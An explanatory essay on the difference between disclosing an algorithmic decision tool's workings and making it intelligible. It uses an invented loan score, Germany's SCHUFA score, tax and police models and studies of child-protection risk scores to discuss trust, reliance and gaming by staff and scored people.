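# Transparency and Intelligibility in Algorithmic Decision Tools: When Showing a Model's Inputs Lowers Trust and Invites Manipulation

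## What is the difference between a transparent tool and an intelligible one?

Algorithmic decision tools are statistical models used to guide or make decisions. Banks use them to grant loans, tax authorities to pick returns for audit, police forces to plan patrols, and child-protection agencies to judge which reports of abuse need a visit. The tool takes in data about a case, such as a person's income or number of past referrals, and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A staff member may weigh the score against the rest of the file, or the score alone may determine the decision.

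Many people want algorithmic decision tools to be open. They hope that staff who can see how a model works will trust it more and use it better, and that the people it scores will be able to challenge wrong results. Others argue that openness can backfire, because staff may reject a good model if they dislike one of its inputs, or adjust the data until the model gives the answer they want. A tool can be quite open and still baffle the people who deal with it, so anyone weighing these views has to distinguish what an organisation discloses about the tool from what a given person understands of it.

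### An invented loan score

Imagine a bank that scores loan applicants with this formula, where both amounts are in thousands of euros:

score = 40 + 10 × monthly income − 2 × liabilities

The bank approves anyone who scores at or above the cut-off of 50. Income and liabilities are the inputs, or predictors. The weights, 10 and −2, set how much each input changes the score. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month and owes €8,000 scores 40 + 20 − 16 = 44, so the bank refuses her.

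A real bank would estimate the weights from records of past loans, so that higher scores went with fewer defaults. The cut-off depends on how many bad loans the bank will accept, so the bank can't get it from the data alone. Real tools also tend to have more variables. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on such systems in the public sector, including a police contractor who began with 18,000 variables and cut them to 8 so that people could see how the model worked.

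### What the bank could tell her

The bank might start by explaining the purpose of the score and the outcome it predicts, such as whether a borrower will fall three months behind on payments within two years. The applicant then knows that the bank refused her because it expects her to have trouble repaying, rather than because it suspects fraud, but she cannot check anything yet. Some organisations deliberately disclose no more than this, even to their own staff. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) describes a tax agency that told its auditors what a model was looking for and in which group of businesses, but withheld the risk indicators.

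She can check a list of inputs for errors. If she paid off a €5,000 car loan last month and the bank's records still show it, the 8 should be a 3, her score should be 54, and the refusal is a mistake. She also learns what the bank ignores, such as her ten years with one employer.

She can recompute her score of 44 from the weights and the constant of 40. She can also see from the weights that an extra €1,000 of monthly income counts for as much as €5,000 less debt. But she needs the cut-off to know whether 44 is nearly enough or far too low. The cut-off is six points higher, a gap she could close by owing €3,000 less or earning €600 more a month.

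The applicant could be given reasons for her particular case, either with all of this or instead of it. De Laat (2017) notes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that American law already requires credit bureaus to tell consumers, on request, the key factors that lowered their score. Such a list depends on the baseline, so the same formula can produce different lists that are both true. Measured from zero, the applicant's income added 20 points and her liabilities took away 16, so her liabilities are the only factor against her. Compared with a successful applicant who earns €3,000 and owes €6,000, and therefore scores 58, she is 10 points behind on income and 4 behind on liabilities, so low income becomes the main reason.

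Finally, the code the bank runs adds very little for an applicant who already has the formula. A specialist might learn more from it, because code can do things the published formula doesn't show, such as treating a blank field as zero or reading a yearly income where the formula requires a monthly one.

Even the code does not show why €1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points and not three, because the bank estimated the weights from past loans. For this reason, Vaughan and Wallach argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that people sometimes need to understand a tool's data, or its record of accuracy, more than they need to understand the model.

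Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a model. It comes in degrees, as an organization may disclose only the model's purpose, or also its inputs, weights, cut-off and code. An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output, often a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score. A tool is intelligible to a particular person if that person understands it well enough for their task. A bank can send facts and explanations to all its customers and still not know whether any of them understood.

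### Where the word "intelligibility" comes from

The term "intelligibility" is older than the present argument about decision tools and comes from work on "context-aware" systems. These are buildings, devices and office software that sense who is present and act on a guess about what those people want, for instance by rerouting a phone call. Bellotti and Edwards, then at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that because such systems will often guess wrong, the systems should be able to show the person using them "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it".

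Their simplest example is a thermostat, which displays the temperature it is set to reach. If the room is sweltering and the display shows a sensible setting, the owner can work out that the air conditioning has broken down. She can do this without ever having seen a wiring diagram, because she knows enough about how the system works to notice when it has failed.

The word "intelligibility" stayed mostly in human–computer interaction until machine learning researchers took it up. Vaughan and Wallach borrow a scheme from a European Commission expert group that splits transparency into three parts. Traceability means that developers document their goals, assumptions and design choices. Communication means that they are open about where they use the technology and what its limits are. Intelligibility means that the people concerned can understand and monitor the system to the extent their own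 goals require. Bellotti and Edwards had required the system to display certain things. Vaughan and Wallach instead judge it by whether particular people can then do what they set out to do. They want researchers to test this by experiment, since an explanation doesn't guarantee it.

Writers don't use these terms consistently. The expert group called intelligibility "explainability", others prefer "interpretability", and Vaughan and Wallach observe that researchers often use all of these interchangeably. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) uses "intelligible" to cover them all. It is clearer to use "transparency" and "intelligibility" for separate things, because treating intelligibility as a part of transparency, as the expert group did, makes it awkward to describe a tool that users don't understand at all even though its owner has published everything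 about it.

### Published but obscure, secret but clear

Germany has a recent example close to that awkward case. In March 2026 the credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, introduced a score that it calls the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks. Its design resembles that of the invented loan score. Each of twelve criteria has published points, which anyone can add up to a total between 100 and 999. The criterion for missed payments, for example, contributes between 100 and 264 points. The previous method used roughly 250 data points, according to PwC Legal.

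*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, shows that people still complained about the score. It collects cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available funds and no debts could not accept his score of 695. Others had dropped a grade or two overnight, with no change in their finances, and could not find out which factors were responsible or how to recover. The federation chose striking cases and warns that they do not indicate how common such problems are. They do show that being able to add up the points is not enough for some people.

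Part of the difficulty is that the points do not answer these people's questions. They wanted to know why their score had fallen, and a change of method is a different kind of reason from a missed payment. They also wanted to know whether they would get the loan or the phone contract. That depends on the lender, who sets the cut-off and may look at other data as well. The lender may even use a different score, since only about 25 percent of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores had moved to the new one when the bureau last gave a figure. Some complaints were about the choice of inputs. The man who asked what his flat had to do with his finances knew that housing was an input and objected to it.

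In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither merely handing over a complex formula nor describing every step in detail meets the duty under European law to explain an automated decision, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it assigned to each of her details. The Court suggested that the national court might be satisfied with a simpler explanation of how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

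The bank in the invented example could do that by telling the applicant, "If you had owed €5,000 instead of €8,000, we would have approved the loan." She then knows what to do next without seeing any weights or cut-off, so the tool is intelligible for her purpose even though its formula is secret. But if the bank adds that an income of €2,600 would also have been enough, and she guesses that the score is a weighted sum of the two inputs, she can draw a straight line through the two cases and work out the decision for every other applicant.

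A clear explanation can also be false. Dun & Bradstreet had told the Austrian woman that it gave certain data about her equal weighting, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this did not match the profile behind the refusal. She could follow the explanation but had no way to check it. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that experts can put a complicated model in terms a consumer understands only if they have access to the underlying formula. This is a good reason to give experts the formula, but not to send it to the consumer. The Court left another route open, requiring a company that claims trade secrecy to show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

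### Who has to understand it

At least four groups deal with a tool like the loan score. Staff, such as loan officers, use it or enter its data. Managers decide whether to buy it and where to set the cut-off. The people the bank scores are affected by the result. Overseers, such as regulators, auditors and courts, check the tool and how it is used. De Laat insists that any call for transparency must specify what an organisation should disclose and to whom. He recommends full disclosure to oversight bodies, an explanation of their own case for affected individuals, and much less disclosure to the general public.

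What makes the tool intelligible depends on what each person needs to do. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against her and what would change the outcome. A loan officer has to recognise the cases the score handles badly, such as a customer who starts a better-paid job next week. A manager needs to know how many borrowers default at each possible cut-off. A regulator may want the weights, the code and the old loan records to find out whether an input is a proxy for ethnicity. Zhou and Danks also sort people by their goals, and argue that those who only use a system rarely need to know its inner workings, though this claim needs support from evidence about users' needs.

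### Trust, reliance and gaming

Trust is a person's belief that a tool is worth using, whether or not the tool deserves it. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, and it is appropriate when people follow the tool where it is right and depart from it where it is wrong. Researchers do not always separate the two. In one experiment that Vaughan and Wallach describe, the measures of trust included both what participants reported and how often they changed their predictions to match the model's.

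A loan officer who knows that the applicant has paid off the car loan, but still refuses her because the screen shows a score of 44, is relying on the score too much. A colleague who ignores the score because she thinks it should count years of employment, and approves people at 30 who go on to default, is relying on it too little. More trust would improve the colleague's decisions but worsen the first officer's. An explanation can even justify lower trust. Vaughan and Wallach cite a system that rated teachers only on their students' test scores, and point out that if administrators had known this, they could have had good reason to trust it less.

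Gaming means changing data or behaviour to get an undeserved result, without changing the thing the model ought to measure. Say the applicant moves €3,000 of her debt into her brother's name and privately promises to pay him back. Her recorded liabilities fall to 5 and her score rises to 50, but she is as likely to default as before. This is external gaming, which is gaming by the people the organisation makes decisions about. If she pays off the €3,000 from her wages instead, she reaches the same score honestly, because she now owes less. The distinction is less clear for some of the consumers in vzbv's cases, who felt forced to stay with a bank or phone company because switching would lose them points. Staying does not make them safer borrowers, but it seems harsh to call the points undeserved.

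Internal gaming comes from the staff who use the tool or enter its data. A loan officer who likes an applicant might enter her income as 2.6 instead of 2, which raises the result from 44 to 50. When Veale asked practitioners about gaming of either kind, most were worried that it might happen but had not yet seen it in a working system. He thought internal gaming deserved particular concern because the staff who use a tool often also collect the data for its next version.

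## Why did practitioners begin to doubt that staff should see a model's inputs?

The doubts came from people who built models for public bodies and then had to get others to use them. Veale's short 2017 paper and a longer 2018 account by Veale and colleagues draw on the same 27 interviews from late 2016. The interviewees worked in tax, policing, child protection, justice, emergency response and interior security, in five OECD countries on three continents. To protect the interviewees, the researchers did not name the countries, but said the United States was not among them.

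No government could supply a reliable list of projects, so the researchers found people through freedom of information requests, news databases and tips from other interviewees. They interviewed each person once, for 40 to 60 minutes. Public bodies often forbid recording, and people talk less freely when recorded, so the interviewer took detailed notes and typed them up the same day. The researchers sought a wide range of experiences rather than a representative sample. Most interviewees were modellers or project managers, so their accounts of how auditors or police officers react to a model describe other people's behaviour.

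### Openness as a way to win support

Several interviewees had found that being open about a model helped win support for it. The head of analytics at one tax agency said that they "have better buy-in" when they show internal customers the logic of a model, and a counterpart at another agency felt the same need to explain. Both agencies had staff who could build neural networks and other hard-to-follow models, but they often decided against using them for this reason. Many of the deployed systems were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum like the loan score into a probability, or random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees.

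The police contractor who cut 18,000 variables to 8 was building a random forest to score gang members for their risk of involvement in knife crime. A random forest is not simple, but a client can at least read the list of its inputs. Before the work began, the contractor and the police had agreed on a target of about 75 percent accuracy. The police preferred a model they could follow to any accuracy beyond that.

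A short list also helped with sensitive inputs. A modeller at another tax agency said that people who aren't sure what a model is doing start to worry that it is picking up legally protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. To address this worry, the police contractor built the model with and without the sensitive variables, showed the police how much predictive power those variables added, and let them choose between the versions, which they could hardly have done without seeing the inputs.

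### Clients who missed their favourite indicator

The analytics lead at the second tax agency felt the need to explain models but had also seen explanations go wrong. The lead said that clients, without even looking at how well a model performed, would "lose faith if their personally preferred risk indicators aren't in a model".

A reasonable person could make this mistake. Suppose that loan officers at the invented bank treat long service with one employer as a strong sign that an applicant will repay. Past records might show that long-serving employees do default less, but mostly because they earn more. Once income is in the formula, years of service add almost nothing, and the modeller drops them. An officer who reads the list of inputs then wrongly concludes that the bank has overlooked an indicator that every experienced colleague knows to be useful.

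Performance figures might change a client's mind, but they are hard to convey. A police modeller who predicted car accidents told Veale and colleagues that the model looked 100 percent accurate to senior managers, because it drew on 40 million records and very few of them involved a crash. Only one in five of the accidents it predicted actually happened. The modeller thought people understood little beyond statements such as "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow". A client who can't interpret the accuracy figure may well fall back on the list of inputs, because the words in it are familiar.

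The remark about lost faith is still one analyst's impression. Nobody counted the clients who turned against a model, or compared them with clients who had never seen the inputs. Other interviewees described resistance that had nothing to do with inputs, so hiding them would not have helped. Police helicopter pilots disliked a system that told them where to fly because they were used to choosing their own route, while motorcycle officers in the same country were happy to ride from one high-risk area to the next. One team's crime maps disappointed the police because they looked like the maps analysts already drew by hand, although the software saved several days of work.

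### What the tax auditors were told

The second tax agency kept the risk indicators from its own auditors "in case they investigate according to them". It told them only the model's target (what it predicts, such as bankruptcy within six months) and population (the group it searches, such as businesses with minor problems).

If the auditors learned that late filing raises the score, they might start to pick out late filers themselves, including many whose overall score is low because everything else about them is in order. The agency believed it could check the model's scores for bias and correct them, but it could not do the same for each auditor's private version of the model. Auditors would then choose cases by a rule nobody had tested, while believing they were following the tool.

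Veale treats this as internal gaming, but the term fits only loosely, since these auditors would be relying on a mistaken idea of the tool rather than seeking an undeserved result. A second worry from the tax world is closer to gaming. One interviewee said that where auditors' pay depends on the fraud they find, an auditor who has discovered a first case might wait for more to build up before acting. This would distort the records used to build the next model, but hiding the current model's inputs and weights would not prevent it, because the auditor doesn't need to know them.

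The fear that staff will distort future data can also be a reason to tell them more. A police modeller tried to predict where human trafficking would occur. After a tip-off, officers began investigating car washes, which they had rarely done before, and the model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. The officers weren't trying to manipulate the model, and the modeller concluded that people who collect data need to hear more about how models use it.

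The agency that withheld explanations from its auditors did provide them to its call-centre staff. When a new model began rejecting deductions that the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, many taxpayers rang to complain, and the agency had to build a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each caller. These staff needed explanations to do their job, whereas the agency thought its auditors could work without them.

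Nobody knows whether the auditors would have investigated according to the indicators, because the agency never let them try. Most of the concern about gaming in these interviews was also untested, and Veale calls it "pre-emptive". One incident looked like gaming at first, but the mother involved was just worried about her child. She rang the police whenever the child was out after 10 pm and reported half an hour later that all was well. Eventually the missing-persons model showed children going missing at ten every night, and the modeller removed her calls by hand.

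### Teachers who might raise the grades

Rayid Ghani described similar worries in a blog post in April 2016, before Veale's interviews. Ghani directed the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, which built models for governments and non-profit organisations. His team had worked with several school districts to develop models that estimated each pupil's risk of not graduating on time, so that schools could give extra help to those who needed it. The models were accurate and easy to interpret, but to the team's surprise, districts did not want teachers to see them.

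The districts feared that teachers would expect their superiors to judge them by how many of their pupils were above a certain level of risk. If the model relied heavily on maths grades, a teacher could lower pupils' risk scores by marking more generously. The pupils would be no more likely to graduate, and the school might no longer pick them out for help. By the time they failed to graduate, it could be too late to blame their ninth-grade teacher.

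Ghani reports this as a fear and gives no example of a teacher doing it. He also suggests that the real problem may be the incentives and the lack of good ways to evaluate teachers. This seems right, up to a point. A teacher who gains nothing from a lower score has no reason to change a grade, however much she knows about the model, and one whose job depends on the score could guess that grades matter without seeing the model's weights. But the districts had to work within the existing incentives, and Ghani says their concern made them less likely to use the model well.

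Chicago's own public schools had meanwhile been doing something close to what these districts wanted to avoid. Since 2007 they had given staff an openly defined indicator of whether a ninth-grader was "on track" to graduate, which required five credits and no more than one failed core course. A teacher could therefore put a borderline pupil on track by changing an F to a D. Roderick, Kelley-Kemple and colleagues (2021), in *The Preventable Failure*, acknowledge the worry that such a measure would encourage schools to promote pupils who weren't ready.

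The share of pupils on track rose from 58 percent in 2007 to 89 percent in 2017. The graduation rate also rose, by 19 percentage points between 2011 and 2017, which suggests that teachers had not merely become more lenient in ninth grade, since many of these pupils should then have run into trouble later. Investigative reports had found inflated data in the district's graduation and dropout figures, and the district changed how it counted, but Roderick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the counting could not explain the growth. Scores on the ACT, a college admission test that teachers do not mark, also rose, according to the To&Through Project (2025).

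This evidence does not rule out that some teachers inflated grades, because graduation also depends on teachers' marks and both groups of researchers belong to the university that developed the indicator. But it suggests that an open indicator based on grades can remain useful once teachers know about it. Chicago's schools used the indicator to find pupils who were missing classes or falling behind and get them help, which is a legitimate way to improve the number.

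### Police officers who could wait out a warning

Ghani's other example is early intervention systems, which American police departments use to spot officers who may get into trouble, so that a supervisor can offer training or counselling. Most use simple rules. Police Chief Magazine's *Building Better Early Intervention Systems* (2016), which Ghani wrote with colleagues and members of the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina, lists the thresholds that department used, including three uses of force in 90 days, three complaints in 180 days and two accidents in 180 days.

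Ghani explains that an officer who knows such a rule and has used force twice in the past 80 days can be a little more careful for the next ten, until the old incidents no longer count. That restraint is good in itself, but if he then goes back to his old habits, his supervisor never gets the warning and he never gets the training. Although the officer is an employee, the system scores him, so his position is more like the loan applicant's than the loan officer's.

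This example has slightly better support than the one about teachers, because several departments complained to Ghani that their existing systems were easy to game, but it is still hearsay. A department could check its records for officers who tend to use force again just after an earlier incident drops out of the count, but neither Ghani nor the article reports such a check. *Early Intervention Systems* (Russek and Fitzpatrick, 2021), a research review for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, mentions a related danger, that officers might do less police work to avoid a flag, but only as a logical possibility.

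Complaint figures are inconclusive. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021) cites an early evaluation in which complaints against flagged officers fell by 67 percent in Minneapolis and 62 percent in New Orleans. The officers may have behaved better, avoided the public, or had an unusually bad spell that would have ended anyway. In another study the council describes, complaints fell both among 118 flagged officers who took a training course and in a matched control group, with no significant difference between the two.

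The more basic fault of the Charlotte rules was that they predicted badly. In a typical year they flagged hundreds of officers who went on to have no adverse incident and missed dozens who did. Keeping the thresholds secret would not have fixed this. The team built a statistical model with hundreds of inputs. In preliminary results, it flagged 12 percent more of the officers who later had an incident than the rules had, and 32 percent fewer of those who didn't. The team planned to show supervisors the four main reasons for each flag. Officers in a focus group, some of them critical of the project, suggested inputs that turned out to be among the best predictors.

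In the blog post, Ghani also rejected secrecy. He thought models that people cannot understand were too dangerous for public policy, and proposed looking for inputs that are clear but hard to manipulate. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which he later wrote with Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, recommended giving reasons to police commanders, to the internal affairs staff who decide whether to intervene, and even to the flagged officer, who could then correct errors or change their conduct. But he and his colleagues knew of no well-designed trial showing that explanations help decision-makers place the right amount of trust in a model, so the hope that openness builds trust was no better tested than the fear that it invites gaming.

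## What do the people who use a risk score need to understand about it?

Veale's evidence about staff was mostly second-hand, but three later studies collected evidence directly from the people who use the scores. All three took place in American child-protection agencies and concerned one family of models that Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues built for several counties.

The agencies use these models at the first step of a case. A teacher, doctor or relative reports that a child may be in danger, and call screeners have to decide quickly whether to send an investigator. They may let abuse continue if they dismiss a true report, or put a family through a distressing and needless inquiry if they act on a false one. The model uses the family's records, including any earlier reports, to estimate how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. The screeners see this estimate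 as a score from 1 to 20.

The screeners in these studies knew very different amounts about the model. In Larimer County, Colorado, researchers showed them reasons for each score. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had told its staff almost nothing. In a randomised trial, also in Colorado, the screeners knew what data the model used and what it predicted, but not why a particular child had scored high or low.

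### Reasons for the case at hand

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County. They began by watching screening meetings for two days, before the model was in use. A team spent five to ten minutes on each report. It listed the factors that made abuse more likely (risk factors) or less likely (protective factors), weighed them against each other, and decided in the last minute or two. Any explanation of a score would have to fit into that time.

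The researchers then gave three teams seven to nine old cases each, with a score but no explanation. The teams tended to ignore the score when they disagreed with it. When asked whether a score had made it reconsider, one team said it had only been surprised to see such a low number. Another looked again at a family's history to find out why the score was so high. One of the teams said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

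In interviews, the screeners asked for the reasons behind each score, the importance of each input and the steps the model goes through. Zytek and colleagues designed five displays in response. The main one listed the inputs for a given child, each with a bar showing how far it had raised or lowered the score. The researchers calculated the bars with SHAP, a common method of dividing a prediction among its inputs.

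For a weighted sum like the invented loan score, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between this case's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,500 a month and owes €10,000, which gives a score of 40 + 25 − 20 = 45. The applicant who earns €2,000 and owes €8,000 loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 points for her income and gains 2 × 2 = 4 points for her debts, which brings her to 44. Similarly, a screener's display might show that a child's age raised her score because she is a baby, and that her two earlier reports lowered it because the average child in these records has more.

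The other displays let screeners change an input and see how the score changes (the "sandbox"), look up similar past cases, see which inputs mattered most to the model overall, or see what past children with a given score had been like. The screeners objected to the display of similar cases because their profession discourages deciding about one family based on its resemblance to another, so the researchers left that display out of the final test.

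In that test, 13 screeners completed 73 analyses of cases that combined real reports, with the names changed, and artificial records. They called the reasons for the individual score helpful in 91.8 percent of the analyses, the display of past children in 20.5 percent and the sandbox in 16.4 percent. None of them called the overall importance of the inputs helpful in any analysis.

This result is not clear-cut. The reasons were on the page that opened by default, and a screener in a hurry may not have looked at the others. Twelve data and social scientists with no experience of child protection took the same test and found the reasons helpful almost as often, in 90.7 percent of analyses. So the high rating does not depend on being able to check the reasons against professional knowledge. Because the records were artificial, the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone made better decisions.

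Zytek and colleagues concluded that screeners had almost no interest in how the model works internally. They took the earlier question about the model's steps as a wish for a broad overview. The screeners had said that the overall ranking of inputs might be useful in training, so the rating of zero applies to its use during a case, when there is little time to study a model.

The screeners' reasons for trusting a score are more worrying. The most common, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with their intuition. A screener who trusts the model only when it agrees with her gets no help from it on the cases she has misjudged.

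### Inputs that puzzled the screeners

The Larimer model was a regression, which statisticians usually consider easy to interpret. It had 461 inputs, and the first version of the display showed all of them, though many had weights at or near zero. Age appeared once as a number and again as a series of bands, such as "less than 1 year old", so a band could have a long bar while the numeric age had almost none. Some true-or-false inputs took effort to decode, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

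One screener noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had substantially lowered a child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The paper does not explain this. Perhaps the agency records a parent's birth date only after dealing with that parent, so a missing date indicates no history with the agency. In that case, the input could predict well and still be a bad reason to leave a child alone. If clerks filled in the form more carefully, scores would rise even though no child was in greater danger.

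Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues report in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the model's inputs, not from the type of model or explanation. Screeners wondered why it mattered that a family received food aid. They were troubled by indicators that seemed unrelated to abuse, whereas the tax agency's clients in Veale's interviews lost faith because a favourite indicator was missing.

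The researchers could solve part of this without changing the model. They showed only the ten most important inputs unless the screener asked for more, merged the age bands into one line by adding up their contributions, and reworded each "false" as a true statement, such as "child does not have siblings". But better wording doesn't help with the birth dates, because the screener already understood that line. Either someone has to tell her why the model uses that input, or the modeller has to remove it.

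The inputs people find clear also vary by profession. Zytek and colleagues found that security analysts looking for hacked computers preferred the raw network logs to the summary figures their model used, because the logs included the suspicious web domains they had to investigate. For online courses, however, a broad concept such as "participation" was more useful than a long list of videos watched and messages posted.

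### How Allegheny's workers filled the gaps

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since 2016. About five years after it was introduced, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours there over two visits, watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers had learned how to run the tool, but few could remember anyone telling them which data it used or how it weighted them, and one screener asked the interviewer about this.

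The county deliberately kept this from the workers because the people who designed and ran the tool feared that staff who knew too much would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Yet the county also published detailed documents about the model online, so the policy could only work on staff who never looked them up. Kawakami and colleagues used such documents to check what the workers believed.

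The workers tried to find out in other ways. They would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the tool, and discuss surprising results across the office. Some ran the tool without a relative and then with that person included, to see how the relative's record affected the score.

Workers correctly believed that earlier reports, younger victims and larger numbers of parents or alleged perpetrators raise the score. But several thought that every additional person raised it, when additional children lower it. A worker who discounts a high score because the family has many children is therefore correcting for the opposite of the real effect. Some also believed that the tool still used welfare benefit records, which the county had removed in November 2018.

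Other results baffled them. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed. Because of experiences like this, some workers considered the tool unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith". Eight of the 13 wanted to know which factors the model used and how it weighted them. Screeners in Larimer County never found such a display helpful, but they were rating it in the middle of a case, whereas Allegheny's workers were speaking after years without any explanation.

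Secrecy may not have prevented manipulation either. One worker guessed correctly that the type of allegation affects the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly. This was a mild form of internal gaming, or perhaps an honest attempt to keep a fair record. Workers can also learn how to change a score by running the tool twice with different relatives. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding the information achieved what the county wanted.

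The study covers 13 people, and their frustration doesn't prove that the tool made decisions worse. In a statistical study accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and co-authors found that introducing the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and White children in both screening decisions and removals from home. They also found signs that children in both groups were better off. A tool can apparently do some good even when its users distrust and partly misunderstand it.

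### A trial in which nobody saw reasons

The best evidence on outcomes comes from a trial in a large, unnamed Colorado county, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned whether the screening team could see each reported household's score. It included 4,681 children and about 170 workers, who worked in teams of roughly five and kept full control of every decision. The workers did not have to look at the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

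The workers knew what the model predicted and what kinds of data went into it, but not the weights. The modellers had used the lasso, a technique that starts from a long list of possible inputs and gives many of them a weight of zero. The long list is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps the list of inputs with nonzero weights private. The screen showed a score for each child and the matching probability of removal, without reasons.

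In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions with an injury, about 13 per 100 children instead of about 17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), just short of the usual standard of 5 in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just met the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. All six were less common when teams could see the score, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely.

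The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6 percent when it had not. Children whose families the teams decided not to visit also came to less harm later, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising reports they could safely leave.

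A score can improve decisions even when people don't follow it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new in the latest report. The meeting notes give this some support. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and mentions of siblings or custody rose by about the same amount. But word counts are weak evidence of what people were thinking, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to consider the family's past.

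The trial shows that trained staff can use a score well without knowing the reasons for it. It cannot show whether reasons would have improved or worsened the results, because neither group had any. It also cannot show that knowing the inputs helped, as Grimon and Mills believe, because all the workers had the same training and the trial randomized only whether they saw the score.

Comparing Colorado with Allegheny also doesn't establish whether knowing more about a risk score helps workers use it. Colorado's better-informed workers seem to have had a better experience with their tool, but they also made decisions in teams and could ignore the score without consequences. In Allegheny, a single screener made a recommendation to a supervisor, and management tracked how often screeners went against the tool.

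### What users need to know

These studies don't agree on everything, but the same few gaps in knowledge caused trouble again and again.

Users need to know what the score predicts. Allegheny's tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious "that a judge will order a child to be removed" within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county's screeners mostly worried about whether the child was safe that night. Some thought a two-year forecast could usefully add to their own view, but nobody had explained how to combine the two. One supervisor feared that colleagues would read "risk" as immediate danger. A low score could then reassure them about a child who was being beaten that week.

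Knowing what a score predicts can also give people good reason to doubt it. One Allegheny screener pointed out that investigating a family itself makes removal more likely, since the agency's staff are "the only ones that can remove the children". A score that predicts removal may therefore partly predict what the agency will do. Several screeners understood what the score predicted and thought it was the wrong target for their job, and showing them the model's inputs would not have changed their minds. A deputy director of the department had given a different explanation in 2018, saying that screeners focused on the current allegation because they didn't trust the score.

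They also need to know what the score leaves out, so that they can take it into account. Workers in Allegheny described a father whose record had raised a child's score although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They knew of parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other, which drove up the count of earlier reports. In another case the score was low, but the caller's description of a visiting relative worried them enough to investigate. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier statistical analysis which found that the county's workers could often detect and override wrong scores, and they think this kind of knowledge explains how.

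To use such knowledge properly, a worker must know whether the score already reflects it. Suppose a caller says that a mother is using drugs. The screener should give the allegation full weight if the score ignores it, but if it has already raised the score, she would be counting it twice. The Allegheny model has used broad types of allegation since 2018, but several workers did not know this or doubted that it mattered. The model in the Colorado trial used the family's history and nothing from the current report, so the rule there was simple.

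Grimon and Mills suggest that this narrowness helped, because the workers knew exactly what was left for them to judge. A model with less data will often predict less accurately, so an agency that follows this advice gives up some accuracy in the hope of better decisions. The trial did not compare a narrow model with a broad one, so the suggestion remains untested.

Third, people who use a risk score need to know how far to rely on it. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, though someone might read it as a 75 percent chance. A score of 20 meant 48 percent, so the model predicted that about half the children with the highest score would stay at home. The screen displayed these probabilities, and the workers knew that they did not rise evenly with the score, but in their meetings the workers seem to have talked only about the score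 itself.

The usual measure of accuracy would help them even less. The Colorado model has an "area under the curve" of 0.76, which means that if you pick one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, the first will have the higher score about 76 percent of the time. This helps a manager choose between two models, but it does not help a screener interpret a score of 12. Allegheny's workers generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range because they had no guidance on how to interpret them, although these were the cases in which they most wanted help.

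Finally, users need to know what to do when they disagree with the score. The organisation sets this rule, and users cannot learn it from the model. Trainers in Colorado explained it with two examples. State law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low. A family with a long history may have a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. Workers could infer from these examples that the score was one piece of evidence and that the decision was theirs.

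Allegheny required an investigation for any score of 18 or more unless a supervisor overrode it and gave written reasons. Workers had heard that analysts discussed override rates at monthly meetings, but they did not know how many overrides were too many. Kawakami and colleagues watched one screener change a recommendation after seeing a score that was high but below 18. "I have to recommend it," the screener said. The screener relied on the tool without trusting it, and more information about its inputs might have made no difference.

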